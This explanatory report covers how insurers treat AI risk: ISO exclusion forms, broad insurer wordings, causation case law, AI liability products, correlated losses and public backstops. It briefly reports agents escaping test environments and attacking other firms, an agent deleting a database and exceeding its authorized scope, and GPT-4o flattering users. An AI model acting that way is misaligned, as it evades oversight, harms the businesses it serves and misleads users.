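An endorsement is a page that changes a standard policy. ISO, now part of the data company Verisk, published its AI endorsements in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to attach them to general liability policies. Claims Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main forms:

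| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for a business's products and finished work |

According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, ISO defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An AI agent built on a language model almost certainly meets this definition, because it acts by generating text and code. A system that only scores loan applications may fall outside it, although a lawyer could argue that a score is a "response".

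The ISO forms would have made little difference to PocketOS, because they change only general liability insurance, which probably wouldn't have paid anyway. They matter much more to businesses whose AI errors can injure someone, such as a builder that uses a chatbot to calculate loads. For most mistakes by office agents, the exclusions that matter most are in professional liability and cyber policies.

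### Broader wording from individual insurers

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability and directors' and officers' policies. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan say Berkley also applies it to fiduciary liability policies, which cover people who manage pension and benefit plans. The exclusion removes cover for any loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, according to the wording quoted by Jones Day.

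Berkley's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which can be predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as content. This would include the loan-scoring system, and probably spam filters and route planners. If a consultant missed a client's deadline because a spam filter hid the client's email, Berkley's wording might let the insurer refuse to cover the client's claim, even if the consultant had never knowingly used AI.

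Other insurers have written their own definitions of AI. Some name autonomous agents, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. Few distinguish AI that a business runs itself from AI inside a service it buys, so an exclusion could apply to a supplier's system that the policyholder doesn't control.

A company's policies can also leave gaps between them. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing each line of insurance separately. A cyber insurer might refuse a claim because nobody broke into the company's systems, while the professional liability insurer refuses the same claim because AI was involved.

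### How many insurers use the exclusions

Nobody has a reliable count of AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings by July 31, 2026, and 2,369 of them were in force. According to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026), there were none in mid-2025.

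The 2,369 records are filings, and one insurer can make dozens of them. If each insurer had filed once in 49 states and the District of Columbia, the records would represent only about 47 insurers. The data therefore don't establish the headline of Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). The article names several large insurers that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April, including Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

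An insurer that files a form doesn't have to use it. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters may attach only to riskier customers' policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Claims Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

State regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusions. Insuraviews, a company that analyzes insurers' filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% of them in the first months of 2026 and rejected fewer than 1%. The rest were presumably still under review, or in states where insurers don't have to wait for approval. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites The Information's reporting that regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI from general liability. Reasons for rejection included overly broad wording, a poor definition of generative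 AI, and conflict with new state AI laws.

### A claim that depends on "arising out of"

Suppose a company installs shelves in shops. An employee asks a chatbot to draft an instruction sheet, and the draft specifies wall anchors that can hold only half the required weight. The employee rewrites part of the draft but keeps the anchors, and a supervisor approves the sheet. A shelf later falls on a customer. The company spends $100,000 on its defense and settles for $400,000.

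A general liability policy with a $1 million limit would normally pay all $500,000, but if the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that an insurer might refuse a claim over an AI-assisted drawing even if staff had reviewed and approved it.

American courts disagree about how close a connection "arising out of" requires. In *Taurus Holdings v. USF&G* (2005), which involved lawsuits against a gun manufacturer, Florida's Supreme Court read the phrase broadly in an exclusion. It required more than a coincidence, but the excluded activity didn't have to be the direct cause of the harm. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993), South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the phrase in an exclusion means only "caused by". Small changes in the facts could matter under either reading:

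| What went wrong | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff copied the chatbot's weak anchors | Insurer can refuse | Insurer can probably refuse, but the company can blame its own failure to check |
| Staff copied the weak anchors, and the installer left out half of them | Insurer can probably refuse | Hard to predict |
| The chatbot chose the right anchors, and the employee changed them | Insurer probably pays | Insurer pays |
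| The chatbot only corrected the grammar | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |

Some courts make the insurer pay when an accident has two separate causes and the policy covers one of them. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol, and the gun went off and injured a passenger when he drove over rough ground. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. California's Supreme Court made the insurer pay because modifying the gun was a separate cause that the policy covered. The shelf company could make the same argument about the installer who left out anchors.

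Jones Day points out that courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and in the policyholder's favor. But that principle helps policyholders most when the wording is ambiguous, and the Florida court found "arising out of" unambiguous.

Many disputes will probably be about evidence. The injured customer would allege that the shelf was badly installed and might not mention AI. An insurer generally has to defend a lawsuit if the allegations could fall within the policy, so it might pay for much of the defense before learning about the chatbot. It would then have to prove the chatbot's role, perhaps from a conversation that the employee had deleted.

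A broad reading of an AI exclusion would remove more cover as businesses use AI more widely. In a survey cited by Insurance Business, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. If nearly every job involved a chatbot at some stage, an insurer could look for a link to AI in almost any claim. PYMNTS cites a law blog's warning that this could make some policyholders' cover illusory. A court might adopt a narrower reading to avoid that result.

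### Performance guarantees and liability cover

Some policies that name AI pay when a system performs worse than its seller promised, while others pay when someone makes a claim against the policyholder. A business could easily mistake one type for the other when buying insurance.

Munich Re's aiSure is mainly a performance guarantee. Suppose a software company promises a bank that its model will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and agrees to pay $50,000 for each percentage point below that. If the model catches only 90%, the company owes the bank $250,000, which its insurer covers. The bank doesn't have to sue or prove negligence. But if the model catches 96%, the guarantee pays nothing, even if one fraud it misses costs the bank $2 million. Such policies also depend on agreed benchmarks and reliable data (Zhu, 2026, *Insurance of Agentic AI*).

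Guarantees are easier to price because both sides can measure accuracy within weeks. They suit models that make the same decision thousands of times. An AI agent that does a different job each day has no single accuracy score to insure, and its worst mistakes may barely change its average performance.

Most of the other products respond to claims by outsiders, although some also cover the policyholder's own losses:

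| Product | Main buyer | What triggers payment | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Firms that sell or rely on models with measurable accuracy | Performance below an agreed threshold | Harm from a model that meets its threshold |
| HSB AI Liability | Small businesses that use AI | A lawsuit over injury, property damage or advertising | A client's purely financial loss |
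| Armilla | Businesses that face claims over their AI systems | Errors, hallucinations or poor performance that harm someone else | The policyholder's own losses |
| Testudo | Businesses that use generative AI | Harm caused by a generative AI system | Harm from AI that isn't generative |
| Cowbell AI Liability | Small and medium-sized US businesses with AI agents | An "AI Incident" | Possibly clients' financial losses |
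| Beazley cyber | Businesses that buy cyber insurance | An insured cyber incident, even if AI contributed | An agent's mistake that isn't an insured cyber incident |

AIUC links its cover for AI agents to the AIUC-1 audits and tests. Zhu describes several of the other products but notes that full policy wordings are hard to obtain and that some descriptions come only from press releases. The gaps listed in the table are therefore partly inferred from what insurers advertise.

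HSB's policy covers much the same harms that CG 40 47 excludes, so it could replace the lost cover for some small businesses. HSB, owned by Munich Re, sells it as an addition to other insurers' policies, subject to regulators' approval. In August 2026, Trades Coverage still found no "admitted" replacement for contractors, meaning a policy from an insurer that is licensed in the contractor's state and uses forms filed there.

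Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering a loss like PocketOS's, but it isn't available until January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says an AI Incident includes an agent exceeding its authorized scope or acting without required approval. The policy would cover the cost of investigating and containing the incident, and Cowbell says it addresses the cost of restoring operations. It would also cover money lost through unapproved transactions and charges from an agent stuck in a loop. But the liability claims Cowbell lists concern discrimination, intellectual property, injury and property damage, and a car rental company's lost income may not fit any of them.

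Beazley's wording mostly confirms existing cover. Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026) explains that Beazley will still pay, on the policy's usual terms, for an insured cyber loss that AI contributed to. This helps a business whose attacker used AI, but it doesn't extend the policy to mistakes by the business's own AI agent.

An agent that attacks another company without being told to is harder to classify. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed such attacks by agents that had escaped test environments, with no reported damage. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording, and one issue is whether an agent counts as an attacker.

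Other products add cover for AI risks to existing insurance. Vouch, which insures startups, extends professional liability cover to hallucinations and algorithmic errors. AXA XL's cyber endorsement is for businesses that develop their own models and covers corrupted training data and some breaches of the EU's AI Act. Chaucer and Armilla combine cyber, professional and AI cover, with rules agreed in advance for dividing a loss that has several causes. This could spare the policyholder a long wait while insurers argue over who pays.

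PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Those limits would probably cover the losses from most documented mistakes by deployers' AI agents, but Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 30 times the highest limit.

### Terms for a risk that changes within a year

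Insurers that cover AI can use contract terms to limit how much a wrong price costs them. Each term leaves some losses with the policyholder:

| Term | How it helps the insurer | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| One-year claims-made period | The insurer can change the price or withdraw each year | An error that a client discovers after the insurer has withdrawn |
| Aggregate limit | Caps all claims in a year, combined | Later claims in a bad year |
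| Sublimit | Caps the least predictable kind of loss | Most of a large loss of that kind |
| Exclusion of upstream model failure | Removes a cause that many customers share | Losses from a model provider's faulty update |
| Duty to maintain controls | Keeps the risk close to the one the insurer priced | Losses while a control is switched off |
| Duty to report model changes | Lets the insurer reassess the agent during the year | Losses after a change that the business didn't report |

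Suppose a business has a policy with an aggregate limit of $2 million, and three clients each claim $900,000 in the same year. The insurer pays $2 million and the business pays $700,000. If all three claims are for deleted data and the policy has a $500,000 sublimit for such claims, the business pays $2.2 million. Many policies also count legal costs toward the limit, which would leave less for the clients.

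An exclusion of upstream model failure would be particularly hard on deployers. A business can supervise its agent carefully and still suffer a loss when its model provider releases a faulty update. The business couldn't recover much from its insurer because of the exclusion, or from the provider because providers cap their liability. The parties would also have to work out whether the update or the business's own instructions caused the failure, and the provider may hold most of the evidence.

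A business that lacks the controls its policy requires can lose the whole policy. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The two sides agreed to void the policy, which left the customer without cover for a ransomware attack. British law is more lenient in some cases: under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally can't refuse a claim over a breached safety term if the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely.

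Insurers also have to choose the right controls. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes a review of 357 AI incidents by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters. She judged that standard cybersecurity controls would not have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. This is one person's judgment of a sample drawn from public reports, but the reasoning is sensible. A login check can confirm that an agent has a valid key, as the agent at PocketOS did, but not whether the agent should delete a database.

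Even careful businesses could find reporting duties hard to follow. They may change their agents' instructions every week, and a provider may update a model without telling them. A vague duty to report "material changes" would invite an argument after every loss. A list of reportable changes would be clearer, such as a switch to a different model, new power to make payments, or the removal of human approval.

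### Correction or withdrawal?

Lam argues that exclusions help keep insurance available, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also considers them a rational response to a risk that standard policies were never designed to price. On this view, insurers were wrong to include AI cover without charging for it, and exclusions let them sell it separately, with its own premium and claims record. Cyber insurance developed this way, and Munich Re put that market at nearly $15 billion in 2025.

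Kenneally thinks insurers are withdrawing cover for AI and that many companies have lost it without realizing. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies, but contractors faced the AI exclusion before they could buy separate AI cover. Separate cover can also be poor value for a small business. Suppose a contractor pays $5,000 for general liability, of which $3,000 covers expected losses, and 2% of those losses come from AI. The exclusion removes $60 of expected losses. If a replacement policy costs $300, the contractor pays five times that amount for the same protection, even if the original insurer cuts its premium by the full $60.

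So far, the correction argument looks stronger for financial mistakes by AI agents, since several insurers now compete to sell that cover. For injuries linked to AI, the evidence up to August 2026 better fits a withdrawal by insurers, at least for contractors. HSB's policy could change that if enough insurers offer it.

Competition may also limit the exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Claims Journal that broad ones could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers would probably charge extra for AI instead. Brokers are also pushing back. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach. In Britain, where Lloyd's made insurers choose between covering and excluding cyber losses, some insurers are now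 adding affirmative AI wording to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

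## Losses that hit many policyholders at once, and who can carry them

One flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. Insurers currently protect themselves with exclusions and low policy limits, which Trout and colleagues consider reasonable for a new market. But these leave any larger loss with the businesses, the people they harmed, or the government.

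### Why adding policies does not remove a shared risk

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to businesses whose agents all run on the same model. In a normal year, each business has a 10% chance of a $100,000 loss, so ordinary losses average $10,000 per policy. There is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update costs every business $1 million instead. The expected loss per policy is

0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $19,900

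That is an average of $19.9 million a year for the whole portfolio, but the insurer pays about $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one.

Let m be the average ordinary loss and v its variance for one policy. Let q be the chance of the common failure, s the loss it causes per policy, and N the number of policies. If ordinary losses are independent, the variance of the average loss per policy is

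(1 − q) × v/N + q(1 − q) × (s − m)²

The first part shrinks toward zero as the insurer adds policies, but the second part doesn't contain N, so it sets a floor that stays the same however many policies the insurer sells. In the example, the floor is 0.01 × 0.99 × $990,000², which gives a standard deviation of about $98,500, or five times the expected loss. Xu and colleagues derive the same floor for AI agents and conclude that pricing each job accurately is not enough without limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support.

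| Number of policies | Standard deviation of average loss, ordinary losses only | With the common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $102,900 |
| 100 | $3,000 | $98,550 |
| 1,000 | $950 | $98,510 |
| 10,000 | $300 | $98,500 |

The common failure happens more than once in 200 years, so an insurer that prepares for the worst year in 200 has to be able to pay for it. As with the restaurants in a pandemic, most of the price would then go to the owners of the capital. A sublimit of $50,000 per policy for common failures would make the cover much cheaper:

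| Per policy | Ordinary losses only | Common failure, $50,000 sublimit | Common failure, no sublimit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $10,000 | $10,400 | $19,900 |
| Capital beyond expected losses | $2,500 | $39,600 | $980,100 |
| 13% return on that capital | $325 | $5,150 | $127,400 |
| **Price before expenses** | **$10,325** | **$15,550** | **$147,300** |

With the sublimit, each business would bear $950,000 of its own loss if the model failed.

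Spreading customers across several model providers helps more than adding customers. If providers fail independently, the floor on variance is multiplied by the sum of their squared market shares, which is 1/3 for three equal providers. One provider's failure would then cost the insurer about $340 million instead of $1 billion. Provider failures would be about three times as frequent, but two would happen in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. The insurer would need about a third as much capital. This saving disappears if the three providers share a weakness and fail together.

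### Where AI losses could accumulate

Trout and colleagues list several ways in which one cause could lead to many AI claims.

| Source | How it could reach many policyholders | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | A flawed update changes every agent built on the model | In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model flattered users and reinforced delusions |
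| Cloud hosts | An outage stops agents at many companies | Insurers have modeled cloud outages for years because of cyber insurance |
| Common tools | A bug in one application affects all of its customers | Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer records |
| Universal vulnerabilities | One attack works on most models, or spreads from agent to agent | Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has caused a major loss |
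| Interacting agents | Agents repeat or amplify each other's mistakes | Small cases in experiments and online |
| Court rulings | One decision makes many businesses liable for the same conduct | Legal changes may have contributed to the US liability crisis of the 1980s |

Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. An insurer that balances its customers across model providers could still have many that depend on the same data centers. The market is clearly concentrated, but these figures are rough. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the top three providers.

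Backups reduce the risk from this concentration. Most application developers keep a connection to a second provider, according to Trout and colleagues, and each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. Companies also replace their AI software so often that a hidden flaw is unlikely to keep causing harm for decades, as asbestos did.

A backup is much more useful when a model stops than when it makes bad decisions. A business will notice within minutes that its agent has stopped answering customers, and can switch to the backup. If the agent has started approving fraudulent invoices, the business may not notice for weeks. Switching could also overload the other providers if all of one provider's customers moved to them on the same day.

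A government can also take a model away from all its customers at once. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A model can also raise losses across the economy without being flawed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If attackers had such a model, businesses that don't use AI would be at greater risk too.

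Losses from interacting agents are the hardest to estimate, because testers usually examine one agent at a time. In one experiment, two agents each correctly identified a message as a scam, but then agreed with each other instead of checking, and became overconfident about the security of the system they were monitoring. Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a simple feedback loop in 2023. Users got it to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online, the chatbot found those posts in later searches, and the persona became easier to bring out. Neither case cost much, but a similar loop among agents that trade or make payments could cost a great deal. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time.

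An insurer may also have the same exposure in several departments. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) describes a report in which the broker WTW warns that a single AI failure could cause losses in several lines of insurance at once. For example, if a bank's lending model fails, the bank might claim on its professional liability policy when customers sue and on its directors' and officers' policy when investors sue. An insurer that caps its AI exposure separately in each department could easily pay twice for the same event.

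### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

The closest real example is a software failure that didn't involve AI agents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

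Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Even the top of that range is about a tenth of annual global spending on cyber insurance.

Insurers paid so little partly because of their contract terms. Cyber policies usually cover lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and many businesses had their computers running again before it ended. Large companies also have high deductibles.

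These terms would give insurers less protection against a faulty AI agent. CrowdStrike's customers lost money because their computers stopped, so the damage ended when the computers restarted. An agent with a bad update might keep working, and it could make more wrong payments or delete more files every hour. A waiting period also does not reduce a liability claim from someone who received the wrong medical advice.

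### Few AI catastrophe scenarios exist

Cyber insurers can test their portfolios against scenarios that Lloyd's and others have built. In 2018 Lloyd's and AIR estimated that an outage of three to six days at a top cloud provider would cost American businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's published a more extreme scenario, in which a cyberattack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

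AI has nothing comparable yet. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still asking modeling companies, universities and regulators to start building formal AI scenarios, as a committee of British MPs had done. CSIS wrote in September that no insurer had credibly priced the risk of many customers depending on the same model.

A useful scenario must specify the event, how it spreads, which policies cover the losses and how much of the insurer's capital they would use. Suppose 50,000 insured businesses use agents built on one model, and an update makes some agents issue refunds that customers aren't owed. If the provider fixes the problem in six hours, perhaps 2% of the businesses have a covered loss, averaging $200,000. Insurers then pay 1,000 claims, or $200 million. If nobody notices for a week and 20% of the businesses have covered losses with the same average, insurers pay $2 billion.

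All these numbers are invented, but the exercise shows which facts an insurer needs. The total varies tenfold depending on how soon someone notices the problem, so the insurer would want to know how quickly its customers check their agents' work.

Trout and colleagues believe private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. That seems plausible, since insurers survived the roughly $40 billion cost of the Los Angeles fires in 2025. But property insurers had decades of fire models and collected premiums for that risk. A loss of the same size from policies that never mentioned AI would be much harder to absorb.

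Their estimate of the wider economic damage is more doubtful. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars of output over five years, as insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. They compare this with the attacks of September 11, 2001, which they say cost about $150 billion in today's money, including lost output. Lives and property accounted for $56 billion of that, so the total was less than three times the direct damage. Several trillion dollars would be more than 20 times the direct damage of the AI disaster. An AI disaster might do more lasting economic harm than September 11 did, especially if investors lost confidence in AI companies, but the comparison doesn't establish a multiple anywhere near that large.

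### What cover AI companies have themselves

Developers of the largest models have very little insurance compared with the losses they could cause. According to CSIS, OpenAI's cover is reportedly capped at about $300 million. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount. CSIS writes that Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement from its balance sheet. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance didn't fully cover the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it.

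When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic thinks the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect insurers to pay for one.

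Sellers reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses with no upper limit. Its total liability under contracts therefore has no cap, although its standard terms cap what most customers can recover. Sellers also reports that the cost of the company's directors' and officers' insurance is rising.

For now, Anthropic's main protection is its own money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance. Anthropic could easily pay for another copyright settlement, but it already needs much of that cash for the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing. A disaster might also frighten away the investors and customers whose money it would need to meet those commitments.

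Smaller developers have no such reserves. A startup with $20 million in the bank and a $10 million policy could cause the same $1 billion loss as a large company, and its victims would recover at most 3% of it.

### How the nuclear industry shares the cost of an accident

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Electric utilities would not build nuclear plants while one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers together offered only $60 million of liability cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 committed the federal government to pay up to $500 million more and capped total liability at $560 million.

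In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with money from the plants' owners. The scheme now has two funded layers:

| Damage to outsiders | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers, from premiums that each site pays in advance | $500 million |
| Second layer | Every reactor owner in the country, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion |
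| Anything more | Nobody in advance; Congress decides what to do | No set amount |

Suppose a nuclear accident causes $5 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 or so reactors split the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. The law limits each reactor's bill to about $25 million a year, so the owners can pay in installments. An owner pays its share even if its own plants have a perfect record, so it has a financial reason to care how its competitors run theirs.

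Above the second layer, the owners owe nothing further, and Congress has promised only to take whatever action it considers necessary. That is a weaker promise to victims than the third layer of government cover that Trout and colleagues describe. The difference could matter a great deal after a severe accident. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation since 2011, several times as much as the two American layers combined.

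No American accident has reached the second layer. The scheme helped an industry get started, but nobody has seen whether it would collect $15 billion from utilities during a nuclear crisis, when regulators might have shut down many of their reactors.

The second layer would also be harder to build for AI. To match it, five leading developers would each have to promise $3 billion, about 19 times the bill for one reactor. AI companies with as much cash as Anthropic could afford this, but a serious accident might hurt all five businesses when the money was due. Many smaller companies and foreign developers would pay nothing unless the law covered them too.

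### How terrorism insurance disappeared and came back

Before September 2001, most American commercial property policies covered terrorism without mentioning it or charging for it. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion at the time. Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, mostly when contracts renewed on January 1, 2002, so insurers would have had to carry the whole risk. ISO drafted a terrorism exclusion, and within months 45 states had approved it.

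The withdrawal affected businesses unconnected to the attacks. Banks required terrorism cover on large property loans, and developers could no longer buy it. A real estate trade group's survey found that owners had delayed or canceled $15.5 billion of projects, although the group was lobbying for government help. Aviation insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would cut cover for harm terrorists caused to people on the ground. The United States and other governments supplied temporary cover, which kept most airlines flying, although Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover grounded commercial aviation.

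The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed in November 2002, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, which can decline it. The government helps to pay if it certifies an attack as terrorism and total insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the program covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

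An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums has a $200 million deductible. If an attack costs it $700 million, it pays the $200 million plus 20% of the other $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the remaining $400 million. Insurers don't pay for this protection in advance. Except after the largest attacks, the government must recover 140% of what it paid through a surcharge on business insurance policies across the country.

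Cover returned quickly. The share of Marsh's large American clients that bought it rose from about a quarter in 2003 to nearly 60% in 2005. It probably also helped that no other attack on that scale followed, and the government has never had to pay a claim. Congress meant the program to last three years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2019, through the end of 2027. These extensions suggest that private reinsurers may never take back a risk once the government carries it for free.

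Most of insurers' exposure to AI losses today is silent coverage, as was property insurers' exposure to terrorism in August 2001. A program for AI similar to the one for terrorism insurance would need to define an AI catastrophe. Officials can usually recognize a terrorist attack, but they might argue for months over whether a faulty model, a careless customer or a hacker had caused widespread losses.

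### A mutual insurer owned by AI companies

A mutual is an insurer that belongs to its policyholders. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani and two colleagues at AIUC (2026) propose one for the leading AI developers. Members would pay premiums into a common fund, agree on safety standards, review each other's incidents and jointly fund safety research. The proposal is modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that also inspects its members' plants.

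Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion loss. A developer on its own needs $10 billion in capital to survive the worst year in 200. Two or more of the five will have such a loss in the same year only about once in 1,000 years, so a mutual insurer covering all five also needs $10 billion. That is $2 billion per member, 80% less than each would need alone.

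If the losses come from a weakness that all five members share, the mutual has to pay $50 billion and pooling saves nothing. This is a serious flaw in a mutual with so few members, especially when they use similar training methods and buy chips from the same suppliers. Members would also have to disclose their incidents to direct competitors. AIUC would be well placed to get work from any new insurer of this kind, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat.

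Still, a mutual could start with a modest fund and grow, and outside investors wouldn't have to understand AI for it to work. It looks most useful when an accident at one company causes a few billion dollars in losses, which is too much for the AI policies now on sale but small enough for the other members to absorb.

### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can also raise money from investors by selling catastrophe bonds. If it sells $100 million of bonds, that money goes into a trust, and the investors earn interest plus an extra payment from the insurer, perhaps 6% a year. The investors lose their money if the catastrophe occurs, as with the World Bank's pandemic bonds. The insurer doesn't have to worry that the investors will refuse to pay or go bankrupt, because the trust already holds the cash.

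This certainty is expensive. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the insurer pays $6 million a year for cover with an expected payout of $1 million. A reinsurer could charge less because it can back several risks with the same capital, whereas each bond needs its own cash. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

Bonds also need a trigger that investors can check. A bond that paid after a 24-hour outage at a named provider would settle quickly, but it would pay nothing if the model kept running and gave dangerous advice. A bond tied to the insurer's claims would match the loss better, but liability claims take years to get through the courts, and the trust would have to hold investors' money until then. The pandemic bonds had a similar conflict between a clear trigger and a useful one.

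Some supporters hope that trading in the bonds would reveal how high investors think the risk of an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because AI companies know far more about their models than investors do. A high price might mean only that investors suspect they're missing something, as the reinsurers in the earlier survey did.

### Making the rest of the industry pay

Under a residual liability rule, other AI developers would pay what the developer at fault could not. Suppose a court awards victims $30 billion, and the developer at fault can pay only $8 billion, including its insurance. The other developers would split the remaining $22 billion, for instance in proportion to their revenue. A developer with half of that group's combined revenue would owe $11 billion.

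The victims would be compensated, and each developer would have a strong reason to watch the others. Trout and colleagues argue that AI companies already share a reputational risk, because one disaster would damage all of them, and that this rule would turn that risk into a financial liability. But careful companies would also have to pay for the mistakes of careless companies they can't control. If the bill were large enough, it could bankrupt a second company, whose share would then fall on the rest.

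The rule would work better alongside clearer liability law. Trout and colleagues discuss strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, which would make a developer pay even if it had been careful. They also suggest making one party in the supply chain the only one victims can sue. Insurers would then know which policy had to pay, and a model provider, a cloud host and a software company wouldn't all have to buy cover for the same accident.

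Legal scholars disagree about punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' actual loss. Limiting them would make losses easier to insure. Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the AIUC report, wants to expand them so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked even when the actual harm was small. If an incident caused $10 million of damage but had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion, the company would owe up to $1 billion more. That would make developers take near misses seriously, but courts would have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, and insurers can't agree on such estimates.

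### A government backstop, and whether it weakens care

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop like Price-Anderson, but introduce it in stages. Private insurers would pay the first part of the losses from a catastrophe, AI companies together would pay the next part, and the government would pay losses above that. Insurers might then offer higher limits, since they would know the most they could lose. CSIS also recommends a national database of AI incidents, because insurers and the government can't price the layers without loss data.

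Critics see such promises as subsidies. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, accepts that the state may have to act as reinsurer of last resort for some disasters but questions why taxpayers should underwrite private technological risk. Vaccines also protect people who don't take them, which gives the public a reason to help pay for vaccine injuries. Tran doubts that AI clearly offers a public benefit of the same kind.

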